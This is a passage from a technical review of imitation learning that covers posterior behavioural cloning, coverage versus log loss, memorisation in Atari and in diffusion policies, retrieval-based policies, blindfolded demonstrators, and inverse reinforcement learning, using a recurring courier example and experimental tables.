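Smoothing also helps when the copied policy is the starting point for training by trial and error. A count table can rule out an action that the learner needs, and training then never tries it. Wagenmaker and colleagues measure how well a policy avoids this by its coverage of the demonstrator's actions. A policy has coverage γ if it gives every action, in every state and at every step, at least γ times the demonstrator's probability. With coverage of 1/50, the learner may need 50 times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a particular action. The count table contains only left turns at B, so its coverage is zero if the courier ever does anything else there.

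With uniform noise, the learner ignores the table with probability α and picks an action at random, so every action is possible. It does this in every state, including those where it has plenty of data and a random action can only do harm. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a problem in which keeping the imitation gap below ε requires α to be at most 32ε, which limits coverage to 64ε/|A|. To benefit from more demonstrations, the learner therefore has to reduce the noise in all states, including the rare ones where it still needs it.

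They propose posterior behavioural cloning, which adds more noise where the learner knows less. For tables, it mixes the count estimator with the add-one estimator:

π̂(a | s) = (1 − α) · count estimate + α · add-one estimate, with α = 1/max(|A|, H, log(HN)),

where N is the number of recorded runs. (The theorem adds a little further smoothing to the second part when N is large.) For a courier with four actions and 20 decisions per run, α is 1/20. The learner would turn right at B about once in 140 visits, but go straight on at A only once in about 2,080. Uniform noise that produced as many right turns at B would make the learner go straight on at A 15 times as often.

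An action that was never taken in n visits to a state probably isn't common there. If its true probability were above 3/n, the chance of never seeing it would be below 5 percent. Add-one smoothing gives the action a probability of 1/(n + |A|). For large n, this is at least about a third of any probability the action is likely to have.

The small α limits how much reward the learner loses to smoothing. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner uses add-one smoothing alone, then after n visits to a state the learner takes a wrong action with probability (|A| − 1)/(n + |A|). Averaging over the demonstrator's visits gives an error rate of at most (|A| − 1)|S|/(N + 1) per step, which is larger than the error from unseen states by a factor of order |A|. Multiplying this rate by an α of at most 1/|A| removes that factor.

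Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture's expected gap is still of order |S|H² log(N)/N, the same as for the count estimator. The mixture's coverage is about 1/(|A| + H), up to logarithms, for actions that the demonstrator takes less often than 1/|A|. The guarantee for more common actions is weaker by a factor of up to |A|. They also prove that no estimator with the same guarantee on reward can have coverage much above 1/|A|, so the method is close to optimal when there are at least as many actions as steps. For the courier, 1/(|A| + H) is 1/24 and 1/|A| is 1/4, which leaves some room for improvement.

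A predictor should choose a different method than a learner that can try each action many times. The mixture gives a right turn at B a probability of 0.7 percent, which is enough for such a learner but is a poor forecast if the courier often turns right there. When the courier does turn right, the mixture has a log loss of 4.9, compared with 1.95 for add-one smoothing and 2.1 for interpolation with the group policy.

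### Tests on robots

Robots rarely see exactly the same state twice, so the practical version estimates uncertainty without counts. It trains many networks to predict the demonstrated action, each on a random resample of the demonstrations, and uses their disagreement at a state to estimate how uncertain the action is there. It then adds random noise to each demonstrated action, in proportion to the disagreement at that state, and trains the final policy on the noisy actions. This policy is a diffusion model, a kind of network that turns random noise into an action and can represent many actions for the same state.

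The main comparison used single policies trained on 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the Libero benchmark. Each policy ran 2,000 times on a task, and a second network learned to score actions from the successes and failures. At test time, the policy proposed several actions at each moment and the robot took the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N sampling.

| Training method | Success before selection | Success with best-of-N |
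|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with uniform noise | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5% | 63.4% |

Comparing the copied policies alone would have shown almost no difference. Uniform noise gave about 40 percent of the improvement over ordinary cloning, which is respectable for such a simple change, but it slightly lowered success before selection.

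The benefits were smaller on three tasks from another simulator, Robomimic. Best-of-N success rose from 68 to 81 percent for lifting a block and from 77 to 85 percent for moving a can. On the third task it rose from 54 to 57 percent, which is within the margin of error. With 1,000 practice runs instead of 2,000, uniform noise did slightly better than the posterior method on the can task.

The team also trained a real robot arm on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob into a pot. After 100 practice attempts, best-of-N sampling succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with the posterior method and 5 of 20 with ordinary cloning. When the task was to pick up a banana, the scores were 16 and 10. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on the banana task in about one comparison out of ten.

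The posterior policy might help because its more varied practice runs teach the scoring network more, or because it offers better actions to choose from at test time. A further experiment on the block-lifting task tested these explanations separately. Using practice runs from the ordinary clone and test actions from the posterior policy gave 83 percent success, about as good as using the posterior policy for both. The reverse combination gave 29 percent, far below the 68 percent from ordinary cloning. So the benefit came from the actions the posterior policy offered at test time, at least on this task.

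### Coverage and log loss

These results seem to conflict with *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which proves that maximum likelihood tends to produce good coverage without added noise. The paper studies language models and defines coverage differently. Its coverage profile is the probability that a whole response drawn from the data distribution is one to which the model gives less than about 1/K of its true probability. If the coverage profile is low, K attempts are usually enough for the model to produce something as good as a response from the data.

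The rate of coverage failures can stay low even when the log loss is infinite. If the courier stops at A 1 percent of the time and the table has no stops there, only 1 percent of the decisions at A are coverage failures. In general, ignoring an action that is missing from n visits probably adds at most about 3/n to the failure rate. A more common action will probably appear in the record often enough for its estimated probability to be within a factor of two of the true value.

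Chen and colleagues extend this to other classes of model, assuming that the class contains the true distribution. Their bound on coverage failures falls as the number of examples, N, grows, and part of it also falls as K grows. The bound does not explicitly depend on the length of the response, H, but log loss can be much more sensitive to length. For one family of models with a single parameter, they prove that any method that picks a model from the family can have an excess log loss of at least H/(4N).

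The same difference appeared in networks trained to find paths through graphs. The excess log loss at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the answer, while coverage barely changed. During training, the log loss kept falling even when coverage was getting worse, so the version with the lowest log loss didn't give the best results when the model had many attempts.

The disagreement with Wagenmaker and colleagues is mostly about what to measure. Chen and colleagues average over the data, so a rare omission counts for little. Wagenmaker and colleagues require coverage of every action in every state. Suppose the courier takes a certain shortcut once in a thousand runs, and a record of 100 runs does not include it. The averaged loss is 0.1 percent, which is almost nothing for a learner that only has to match the courier. But if the shortcut would save ten minutes on every delivery,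 a learner that never tries it cannot discover this and make it a habit through trial and error.

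## Experiments on replayed action sequences in games and robots

A policy can reproduce a recorded sequence by repeating its actions in order, without using its observations. This works until something happens that isn't in the record. Experimenters can test for replay by disturbing the environment, or by starting the policy in a state missing from the data, and checking whether its actions still suit the situation.

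### Replay in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a platform for testing programs on Atari 2600 games. In its original version, each game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions almost always has the same outcome. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this:

1. It treats the entire sequence of actions and observations since the start of the game as the state.
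2. It stores every sequence it has tried in a tree, along with the rewards that followed.
3. Working back from the ends of the branches, it calculates the best total reward available after each action.
4. It follows the best sequence found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to search for a better one.

If the game has no randomness, one visit to each branch is enough. The Brute finds its sequences using the game's score rather than by imitation, so its results show how well replay can work, but not how well a program learns from demonstrations.

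Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from recent screen images. Each program trained for 50 million frames, and its result was its average score over the last 100 games. The team then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, meaning that at every frame the game had a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

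| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. It did badly in Freeway, probably because a player scores only by crossing the entire road, which random changes to a sequence rarely achieve. With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62 and 96 percent of its score in the other four games, while DQN never lost more than 11 percent.

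Under sticky actions, a sequence that changes action 20 times has a 0.75^20 chance, or about 0.3 percent, of running exactly as planned. The Brute also trained with sticky actions, so it could adapt to the delays they cause, but each delay creates a new history, which left it with many branches and few visits to each. The delays affected DQN less because it chooses actions from the recent screen, and a delay of one frame usually leads to a screen much like those it has already learned from.

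Some researchers begin each game with a random number of idle frames, but this is a weaker test. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well, because nothing after the start is random. They also reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone in which a program that had memorised its actions did much worse under several mild forms of randomness. A version trained with some randomness scored lower in the original games but handled disturbances better.

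A memorised sequence can be a useful starting point for further training. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2021) presents Go-Explore, which searches for high-scoring sequences by repeatedly restoring the simulator to promising saved states. These sequences fail if anything varies, and they contain no examples of how to recover from a delayed action. Go-Explore therefore trains a policy with sticky actions, using the sequences as demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score rose from 24,758 for the sequences to 43,791 for the trained policy, but in Gravitar it fell from 13,385 to 7,588. The trained policies beat the average human score in all eleven games tested, but they needed rewards and a lot of extra practice.

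### Legal moves after an unseen opening

Maximum likelihood training on sequences doesn't have to lead to memorisation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the model learned to predict the next symbol by minimising log loss.

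The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. On games outside the training data, the model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check whether the model had memorised games, the team trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02 percent. If C5 games were a quarter of the test set and accounted for all of these errors, the error rate after a C5 opening would still be only 0.08 percent.

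A count table keyed by the moves so far would have no data at any point in a C5 game. Othello-GPT may have avoided this by computing the board position from the moves. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, as Li and colleagues note, so some positions in C5 games probably also occur after other openings. To look for a representation of the board, they trained small classifiers to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activations. The best classifier was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of classifier on an untrained network. When the team altered the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit that board.

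Legality is easier to predict than a person's choice of move, because the same rule applies in every game. The model also had an enormous amount of training data. Another copy, trained on about 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17 percent of the time. Those games were also different in kind, so the higher error rate may not be due only to having less data.

### Diffusion policies as lookup tables

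Robot learners usually have far less data than Othello-GPT. A typical diffusion policy, which generates a short sequence of robot actions at a time, has over 100 million parameters and trains on 50 to 200 demonstrations. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that such policies work by memorising the demonstrated sequences. On this view, the policy finds the training images most similar to the current camera images and repeats the actions that went with them.

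They trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup, with one demonstration for each cup position. The positions were evenly spaced, except for a square in the middle that the team left empty. They then tried four kinds of change:

- They placed the cup between recorded positions.
- They slowly moved the cup through the empty square.
- They moved the cup out of the fixed camera's view.
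- They added distracting objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or dog.

To measure copying, they compared each new path of the arm with the two closest recorded paths:

similarity = 1 − (distance from the new path to the closest recorded path) / (distance between the two recorded paths).

A perfect copy scores 1, and a path halfway between the two recorded ones scores 0.5. If the recorded paths are 10 centimetres apart, a new path 1 centimetre from the nearer one scores 0.9. The score doesn't depend on whether the robot grasps the cup.

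Scores stayed close to 1 in all four kinds of test. When the cup was between recorded positions, the arm followed the path for one of the neighbouring positions instead of a path between them. Even with pictures of a cat and a dog, the arm followed a path very close to a recorded one. With unfamiliar images, the policy tended to follow the same one or two demonstrations.

If the policy is a lookup table, an explicit table should perform about as well, so He and colleagues built one, called the Action Lookup Table. They first trained an image encoder, a network that converts images into short lists of numbers, to give similar numbers to two altered versions of the same observation and dissimilar numbers to different observations. The robot then finds the recorded observation whose numbers are most similar to those of the current one, and carries out the actions that followed it. If no recorded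 observation is similar enough, the method flags the current one as unfamiliar.

The lookup table and the diffusion policy both completed the grasp every time the cup was in a recorded position. The lookup table chose actions in about 0.009 seconds and used 45.5 megabytes of storage, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes for the diffusion policy. In seven tests with distractions, the diffusion policy retrieved the wrong demonstration twice. The most permissive version of the lookup table retrieved the right one five times and flagged the other two observations as unfamiliar.

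The cup was in a recorded position in all of these comparisons, including those with distractions. They therefore show that a lookup table can replace a diffusion policy when the important part of the state recurs. They don't measure how often either method succeeds with the cup in a new position, where copying a nearby path might not be accurate enough.

He et al. also tested whether memorisation was necessary. They held back a third of the demonstrations and found that loss on these was lowest at about training step 650. At that point, the policy still couldn't accurately reproduce the actions in its training demonstrations. Stopping there would have avoided overfitting as measured by held-out loss, but produced a poor robot policy.

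### Replies to the lookup-table claim

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, accept that a lookup table may explain success on simple tasks, but not on tasks that need precision. Their main example is Tool-Hang, a simulated task with a difficult insertion. A nearest-neighbour policy succeeded in at most 12 percent of attempts. Networks that generate actions from noise averaged 54 to 75 percent, depending on their architecture, and networks that directly predict a single action averaged 36 to 64 percent.

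This result is evidence against simple lookup, but it isn't a direct test of He and colleagues' method. Pan and colleagues' nearest-neighbour policy blends the actions from five neighbours, while the Action Lookup Table uses a trained encoder to choose one sequence and copies it. A blend of several good insertions may miss the hole even if each would have worked alone.

Pan and colleagues suggest that networks that generate actions in several steps do well because their actions stay close to combinations of those demonstrated in similar states. This is less restrictive than copying, but still keeps the robot from acting erratically in an unfamiliar state. With one architecture on Tool-Hang, using three generation steps instead of one raised success from 6 to 72 percent, while the error on held-out demonstrations barely changed (0.093 with one step and 0.092 with three). As with Cowling's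 robot arm, prediction error did not reliably indicate success.

The amount of data also matters. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, trained diffusion policies on an artificial task in which every observation had four separate ranges of valid actions, and the demonstrator chose each range equally often. With 1,000 observations and one recorded action for each, the policy almost always repeated the recorded action when tested on those observations. The count table had the same problem at junction B. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 revealed hardly any more of the valid ranges.

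The memorised actions often didn't suit new observations, because the ranges of valid actions change with the observation. For 58 percent of the new observations tested, fewer than 15 of the policy's 1,000 samples were valid. But with 100,000 recorded observations, the policy rarely copied a training action and came close to the demonstrator's full range of choices. The revised abstract of *Demystifying diffusion policies* (2025) likewise reports that a robot policy with substantial pre-training could interpolate between actions and handle unfamiliar images. Memorisation therefore seems to depend on the balance between model size and data, not just on using a diffusion model.

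Chew Chia and colleagues also tried recording several actions for the same observation while keeping the total at 1,000 actions. Policies trained on 10 or 100 actions per observation still memorised, but what they memorised was much closer to the demonstrator's distribution. In a simulated truck-unloading task, this worked better as a starting point for search than adding noise by posterior behavioural cloning. But collecting the data took about 30 times as much computation as ordinary recording and required a demonstrator who could choose again from the same state.

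### Adjusting what the learner retrieves

A learner can also use recorded actions without copying them. If the nearest recorded cup was two centimetres to the right of the current one, a sensible policy would shift the recorded reach two centimetres to the left. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, train a network to make this kind of adjustment. For a new state s, their method retrieves the k closest recorded states s_i with their actions a_i and computes

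action = (1/k) · Σ over neighbours i of f(s_i, a_i, s_i − s).

The network f outputs an action for each neighbour, using the difference between that neighbour and the new state. The policy averages these actions. Training adjusts f to make the average match the demonstrated action, so it needs only the usual demonstrations.

The team compared this method with behaviour cloning and two simpler retrieval methods on simulated walking and running tasks. One retrieval method copies the nearest neighbour's action, and the other fits a local regression to several neighbours. The table shows average rewards over 100 trials.

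| Task | Copy nearest action | Local regression | Behaviour cloning | Difference-aware retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 712 | 1,704 | 2,314 | 3,546 |
| Ant | −306 | 847 | 2,376 | 4,383 |
| Walker | 419 | 1,485 | 2,658 | 4,894 |
| HalfCheetah | −179 | 1,946 | 1,063 | 5,515 |

Copying did worst on every task. A walking figure constantly reaches slightly new positions, and an action that kept the demonstrator upright may tip over a figure that is leaning a little further forward. Difference-aware retrieval also improved simulated robot manipulation, raising success from 47 to 72 percent for stacking cubes and from 37 to 63 percent for threading a needle-like tool through a ring. When the policies used image features instead of exact positions, success rose from 44 to 75 percent for stacking and from 38 to 76 percent for threading. On a real arm that had to screw a leg into a table,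 success rose from 44 to 92 percent over 50 trials.

Pfeifer and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered on the stacking task. Performance dropped sharply when they replaced the differences with the new state itself, but leaving out the neighbours' actions had only a modest effect. This suggests the main benefit comes from describing the new state relative to a familiar one. The network might still infer much of the missing action from the neighbour's state, so the test doesn't entirely rule out a role for copying.

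They also examined six runs in which behaviour cloning failed and their method succeeded. When the two policies' rewards began to diverge, the state was less likely than 99 percent of the training states, but the difference between it and its neighbours was not unusually rare. A learner can thus encounter a new state that differs from a recorded one in a familiar way. Because the six runs were selected for this contrast, they can't show how often this explains the improvement.

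The averaging step assumes that similar states call for similar actions. If one neighbour's action passes an obstacle on the left and another's passes it on the right, the average may steer straight into it. Pfeifer and colleagues therefore describe a version that combines the neighbours' actions into a distribution with several peaks. On Push-T, a simulated task in which similar states can call for different actions, its success rate was over 20 percentage points higher than that of behaviour cloning.

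### Demonstrators who see less

Some demonstrations generalise poorly because the demonstrator relied on details specific to one task. For example, a courier who knows the address follows a route that makes sense only for that delivery, while one who has to search for it might check each side street in order, which would also work in another district.

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) tested this by hiding information from the demonstrators but leaving it in the training data. In a video game, people guided a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Ordinary demonstrators saw the whole maze, while "blindfolded" ones saw only the area around the mouse and had to explore. The two learners, one for each group, trained on images of the whole maze and had a memory of earlier observations, which a learner needs to copy a search.

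One learner copied ordinary demonstrators and another copied blindfolded ones, each using 20 demonstrations from each of 200 mazes. Both came close to the maximum score on those mazes. On new mazes, the learner that copied ordinary demonstrators got slightly worse with further training, while the other kept improving. The same happened in a harder game with keys and locked doors.

Exploration takes longer, so the blindfolded demonstrators also produced more data per run. In a separate test on 100 mazes, their runs averaged 51.6 steps, compared with 28.6 for ordinary demonstrators. To match the total steps in the blindfolded demonstrators' 2,000 runs, the ordinary learner was given 4,600. It still overfitted, so the content of the demonstrations must have mattered as well as their length.

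The team then tested a real robot arm that had to insert pegs of different shapes into matching holes. People controlled the arm using images from its cameras, and software hid the hole's shape from the blindfolded demonstrators. The team also tried adding random noise to the whole image. They trained all the policies compared below on square and star-shaped pegs.

| What the demonstrator saw | Square (trained) | Star (trained) | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
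|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Severe noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole hidden | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Hiding the hole from the demonstrators raised the robot's success rate on the new shapes from about 20 percent to nearly 100. It also helped with the trained shapes, probably because the demonstrations included more small corrections that the robot could use when lighting or its own movements varied. Severe noise was much less useful because the demonstrators succeeded only 58 percent of the time, so a blindfold has to leave them enough information to complete the task.

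Zisselman and colleagues support these results with a bound on how much reward the learner loses on new tasks. For m demonstrated tasks, the part of the bound for generalisation between tasks is proportional to √(I/m), where I is the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal representation of what they have observed. This measures how much the representation reveals about the task. Cutting I to a quarter reduces this part of the bound as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Another part covers any reward the demonstrator loses by acting on less information. In a maze that rewards only reaching the cheese, a slower route need not reduce the reward.

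This approach is useful when the learner will act, because the learner can choose which behaviour to copy. The approach would predict ordinary couriers poorly, because their turns depend on information that the blindfold hides. A policy trained on blindfolded demonstrators would predict searching where real couriers ride directly to the address.

### When a copied action fits a new state

Copying works best when the current state closely matches a recorded one. Exact matches are easy to get in Atari games without randomness, and the robot tested by He and colleagues had near matches when the cup was in a recorded position. Sticky actions and new peg shapes make matches rarer, so the learner depends more on how it measures similarity.

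He and colleagues showed how much that measure can matter by also testing a lookup method that compared observations pixel by pixel. It found the right demonstration for every recorded observation, but completed only 63 percent of grasps on the real robot, compared with 100 percent for the version with a trained encoder, which had the same demonstrations available. Images in a new attempt differ slightly from the recorded ones, and pixel distance probably gives too much weight to irrelevant differences such as lighting. Similarly, Pfeifer and colleagues' method performed poorly when they replaced the nearest neighbours with random ones.

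How often the policy uses new observations also matters. The Action Lookup Table and diffusion policies can use new images to choose each short sequence of actions, rather than choosing the entire run at the start. Successive sequences may come from different demonstrations, so the robot can combine recorded actions into a run that nobody demonstrated. This gives it a chance to correct errors even if every sequence is copied from a demonstration.

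More frequent lookups aren't always better. In Pan and colleagues' Tool-Hang test, the nearest-neighbour policy never succeeded when it retrieved a new action at every step. Its success rate was 4 percent with sequences of 8 actions, 12 percent with 16 and 2 percent with 32. The robot may keep switching between demonstrations that approach the hole in different ways when sequences are very short, and it continues for too long after an error before using a new observation when they are long.

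## Inferring rewards from sparse choices: simulation studies

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a demonstrator's goal and apply it to states missing from the data. To do this from sparse data, the learner needs a reward function with few unknown parameters and a model of how actions change the state.

Suppose the courier can choose between two routes to the depot at each junction. Each minute a route saves multiplies the odds that the courier takes it by the same unknown factor. At A, the left route is one minute faster, and the courier went left 60 times and right 40 times, so the factor is about 1.5. The record has no choices at junction C, but the map shows that the right route from there is three minutes faster. The odds of a right turn at C are therefore 1.5³ to 1, or about 77 percent. The same factor gives a prediction at every other junction on the map.

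An error in that factor also affects every junction. With 100 visits to A, the 95 percent confidence interval for the factor runs from about 1.0 to 2.2, so the probability at C could be between 50 and 92 percent.

A wrong assumption about the courier can do more damage. Suppose the left route at A is a minute slower, and the courier prefers it only because of a mistaken belief about the streets. A learner that assumes the courier chooses well will infer that the courier likes slow routes, and will give the faster route at C a probability of 23 percent. A count table would still predict the choice at A correctly, but would have no data on C. Records from other junctions could correct the learner's estimate if the courier usually chose the faster route there. But if the courier makes the same kind of mistake everywhere, we can't tell the mistake from a preference using the records alone.

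### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of k known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Each feature is a number between 0 and 1, such as whether a street is steep, and the weights are unknown. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of the features it collects on average:

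μ(π) = E[Σ over t of γ^t · φ(s_t)],

where the discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later steps count for less. The policy's expected reward is then w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the difference in reward between two policies can't exceed the distance between their feature expectations.

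A learner can use this to match the demonstrator's reward without knowing the weights:

1. Average the discounted feature totals over the demonstrator's runs.
2. Start with any policy and use the model of the environment to calculate its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. If this margin is below a chosen threshold ε, go to step 6.
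5. Otherwise, calculate the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 3.
6. Mix the policies on the list so that their average feature expectations are as close as possible to the demonstrator's. At the start of each run, the learner picks one policy at random, using the mixing proportions, and follows it throughout.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the procedure ends after a limited number of rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most ε if the number of recorded runs is at least

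2k · log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

This formula does not depend on the number of states. With 64 features, it gives about 100,000 runs to get within 10 percent of the maximum possible reward with 95 percent probability. Like the bounds for tables, it is far too pessimistic for ordinary problems. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in approximating it as one.

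The guarantee is about reward, so it's of little use for predicting choices. Suppose travel time is the only feature and the courier always takes a six-minute route. A learner that takes a five-minute route half the time and a seven-minute route the other half matches the courier's average exactly. But it gives the courier's route zero probability, so its log loss is infinite.

### Comparison with "mimic the expert"

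Abbeel and Ng tested feature matching on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The learner could move in four directions, but 30 percent of attempts produced a random move instead. The grid was divided into 64 square regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward. Each region had its own feature, so the learner had to infer 64 weights for 16,384 states. The demonstrator followed the best possible policy.

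The simulations compared feature matching with three simpler learners. "Mimic the expert" copied the demonstrator's action in recorded cells and acted randomly in all others. The other two used one rule for each region: one chose each action as often as the demonstrator had there, and the other always took the demonstrator's most common action.

Feature matching approached the demonstrator's performance after a few runs, while the other methods needed far more. A run of 100 steps visits at most 0.6 percent of the cells, so after a few runs the mimic probably acted randomly most of the time. The regional rules initially did better than the mimic but never reached the demonstrator's level. They used the same 64 regions as the reward learner, but grouped actions instead of rewards. Every cell in a region has the same reward, but the best direction to move depends on the learner's position within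 the region.

The reward learner had two advantages in this comparison. It had the exact transition probabilities, which the mimic did not use, and its features matched the true structure of the reward. It needed even fewer runs when Abbeel and Ng also revealed which regions had a non-zero reward. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct reward structure and a correct model can help together, but it does not separate their effects.

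Abbeel and Ng also applied the method to a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The learner reproduced every style recognisably, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. For that style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learner, but the demonstrator spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane and the learner only 32 percent. They picked each final policy by inspecting the candidates, so this is weaker evidence than the grid experiment.

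### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

To predict individual actions, the learner also needs a rule for how the demonstrator chooses. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the choices are. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, describe a version with three linked formulas:

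Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ over a of exp Q(s,a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of state s, s′ is the next state, and β is the discount factor.

The second and third formulas follow from a short calculation. Under the soft optimality assumption, the demonstrator chooses probabilities π(a) in each state to maximise Σ π(a) · (Q(s,a) − log π(a)), where the −log π(a) term gives the entropy. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1 shows that Q(s,a) − log π(a) is the same for every action. Each probability is therefore proportional to exp Q(s,a), and substituting this back gives V(s).

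The learner can fit the weights as follows:

1. Guess the weights and calculate the reward for every state and action.
2. Start with V = 0 everywhere and apply the first two formulas repeatedly until the values settle.
3. Use the third formula to calculate the policy and the probability of the recorded actions.
4. Adjust the weights to make the recorded actions more likely, and repeat from step 2.

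Step 4 is another form of feature matching. In a deterministic environment with finite runs and no discounting, multiplying the action probabilities along a run cancels the intermediate values and leaves exp(total reward − V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The derivative of its logarithm with respect to a feature's weight is the amount of that feature in the run minus the amount the policy collects on average. The likelihood is therefore highest when the two amounts are equal. This procedure selects the most random of all the policies that match the features.

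For the courier with routes of five, six and seven minutes, the model gives each route a probability of one third. This lowers the log loss from infinity to 1.10, but the prediction is still poor because travel time alone can't explain why the courier always takes the six-minute route.

### When several rewards fit the same behaviour

The same behaviour is compatible with many rewards. Take any function f that assigns a number to each state, and define

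r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s) − β · E[f(s′)].

Under r′, every Q(s,a) and V(s) rises by f(s). The differences in Q between actions in a state don't change, so the policy stays the same. No amount of data on that policy can show which of the two rewards is correct.

A learner that acts or predicts in the same environment can use either reward, because both give the same answer. The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose the right turn at C leads to a bridge, and set f to 2 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The turn towards the bridge now earns 2 points less and leaving the bridge earns 2 points more, so the total for the route is unchanged. Then roadworks divert the right turn around the bridge without making it slower. Under the original reward, the probability of a right turn is still 77 percent. Under the altered reward, it falls to 31 percent, because the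 courier loses 2 points on the turn and no longer gets them back.

One remedy is to assume that we know the reward for one action in each state, which Kang and colleagues call the anchor action. Given this reward, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, the policy uniquely determines the reward in the states that the demonstrator can reach. But an incorrect anchor reward fits the behaviour just as well, so researchers can't detect the mistake from the data.

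Sparse records create another ambiguity. If every recorded choice is between flat streets, the learner can't estimate how much the courier dislikes hills, so its predictions at steep junctions will depend on an arbitrary weight for hills. An anchor for each state doesn't supply this information.

### Estimating feature counts from few runs

Feature matching needs an accurate estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations, which a small number of runs may not provide. Boularias and Chaib-draa (2010), in *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, show that this can ruin the inferred policy when actions have random effects. If the recorded runs miss a region that contains a reward, the feature count for that reward is zero and the learner has no reason to go there.

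They studied maximum margin planning, which looks for weights that make the demonstrator's policy better than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the number of actions on which they differ. Their correction, called bootstrapping, uses the assumption that the demonstrator is also near-optimal in unrecorded states:

1. Keep the demonstrator's action in every recorded state.
2. In all other states, fill in the actions that earn the most under the current weights.
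3. Use the known transition probabilities to calculate the feature counts of this completed policy.
4. Compare these counts with those of the best alternative policy, update the weights and return to step 2.

The procedure is somewhat circular because the weights determine the missing actions, which then affect the weights. The search can therefore settle on a wrong answer. Boularias and Chaib-draa prove that the number of points where it can settle is at most |A| raised to the number of unrecorded states. They also prove that the true weights, suitably scaled, are one of these points if the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one, but the search may not find them.

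In the main test, the learner had ten runs of 50 steps on a grid where moves succeeded 90 percent of the time. The table shows the average reward per step.

| Grid | Features | Demonstrator | Nearest neighbours | Margin method | Margin method, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
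| 24 × 24 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The margin method earned almost nothing without the correction, but with it the learner came within 12 percent of the demonstrator in five of the six settings. It failed on the larger grid with 576 features, one for each cell. A reward with a separate weight for every state is a table too, and the demonstrations contain no direct information about its unvisited cells. The smaller grid with 256 features also had one per cell, but 500 recorded steps can cover a larger share of 256 cells than of 576.

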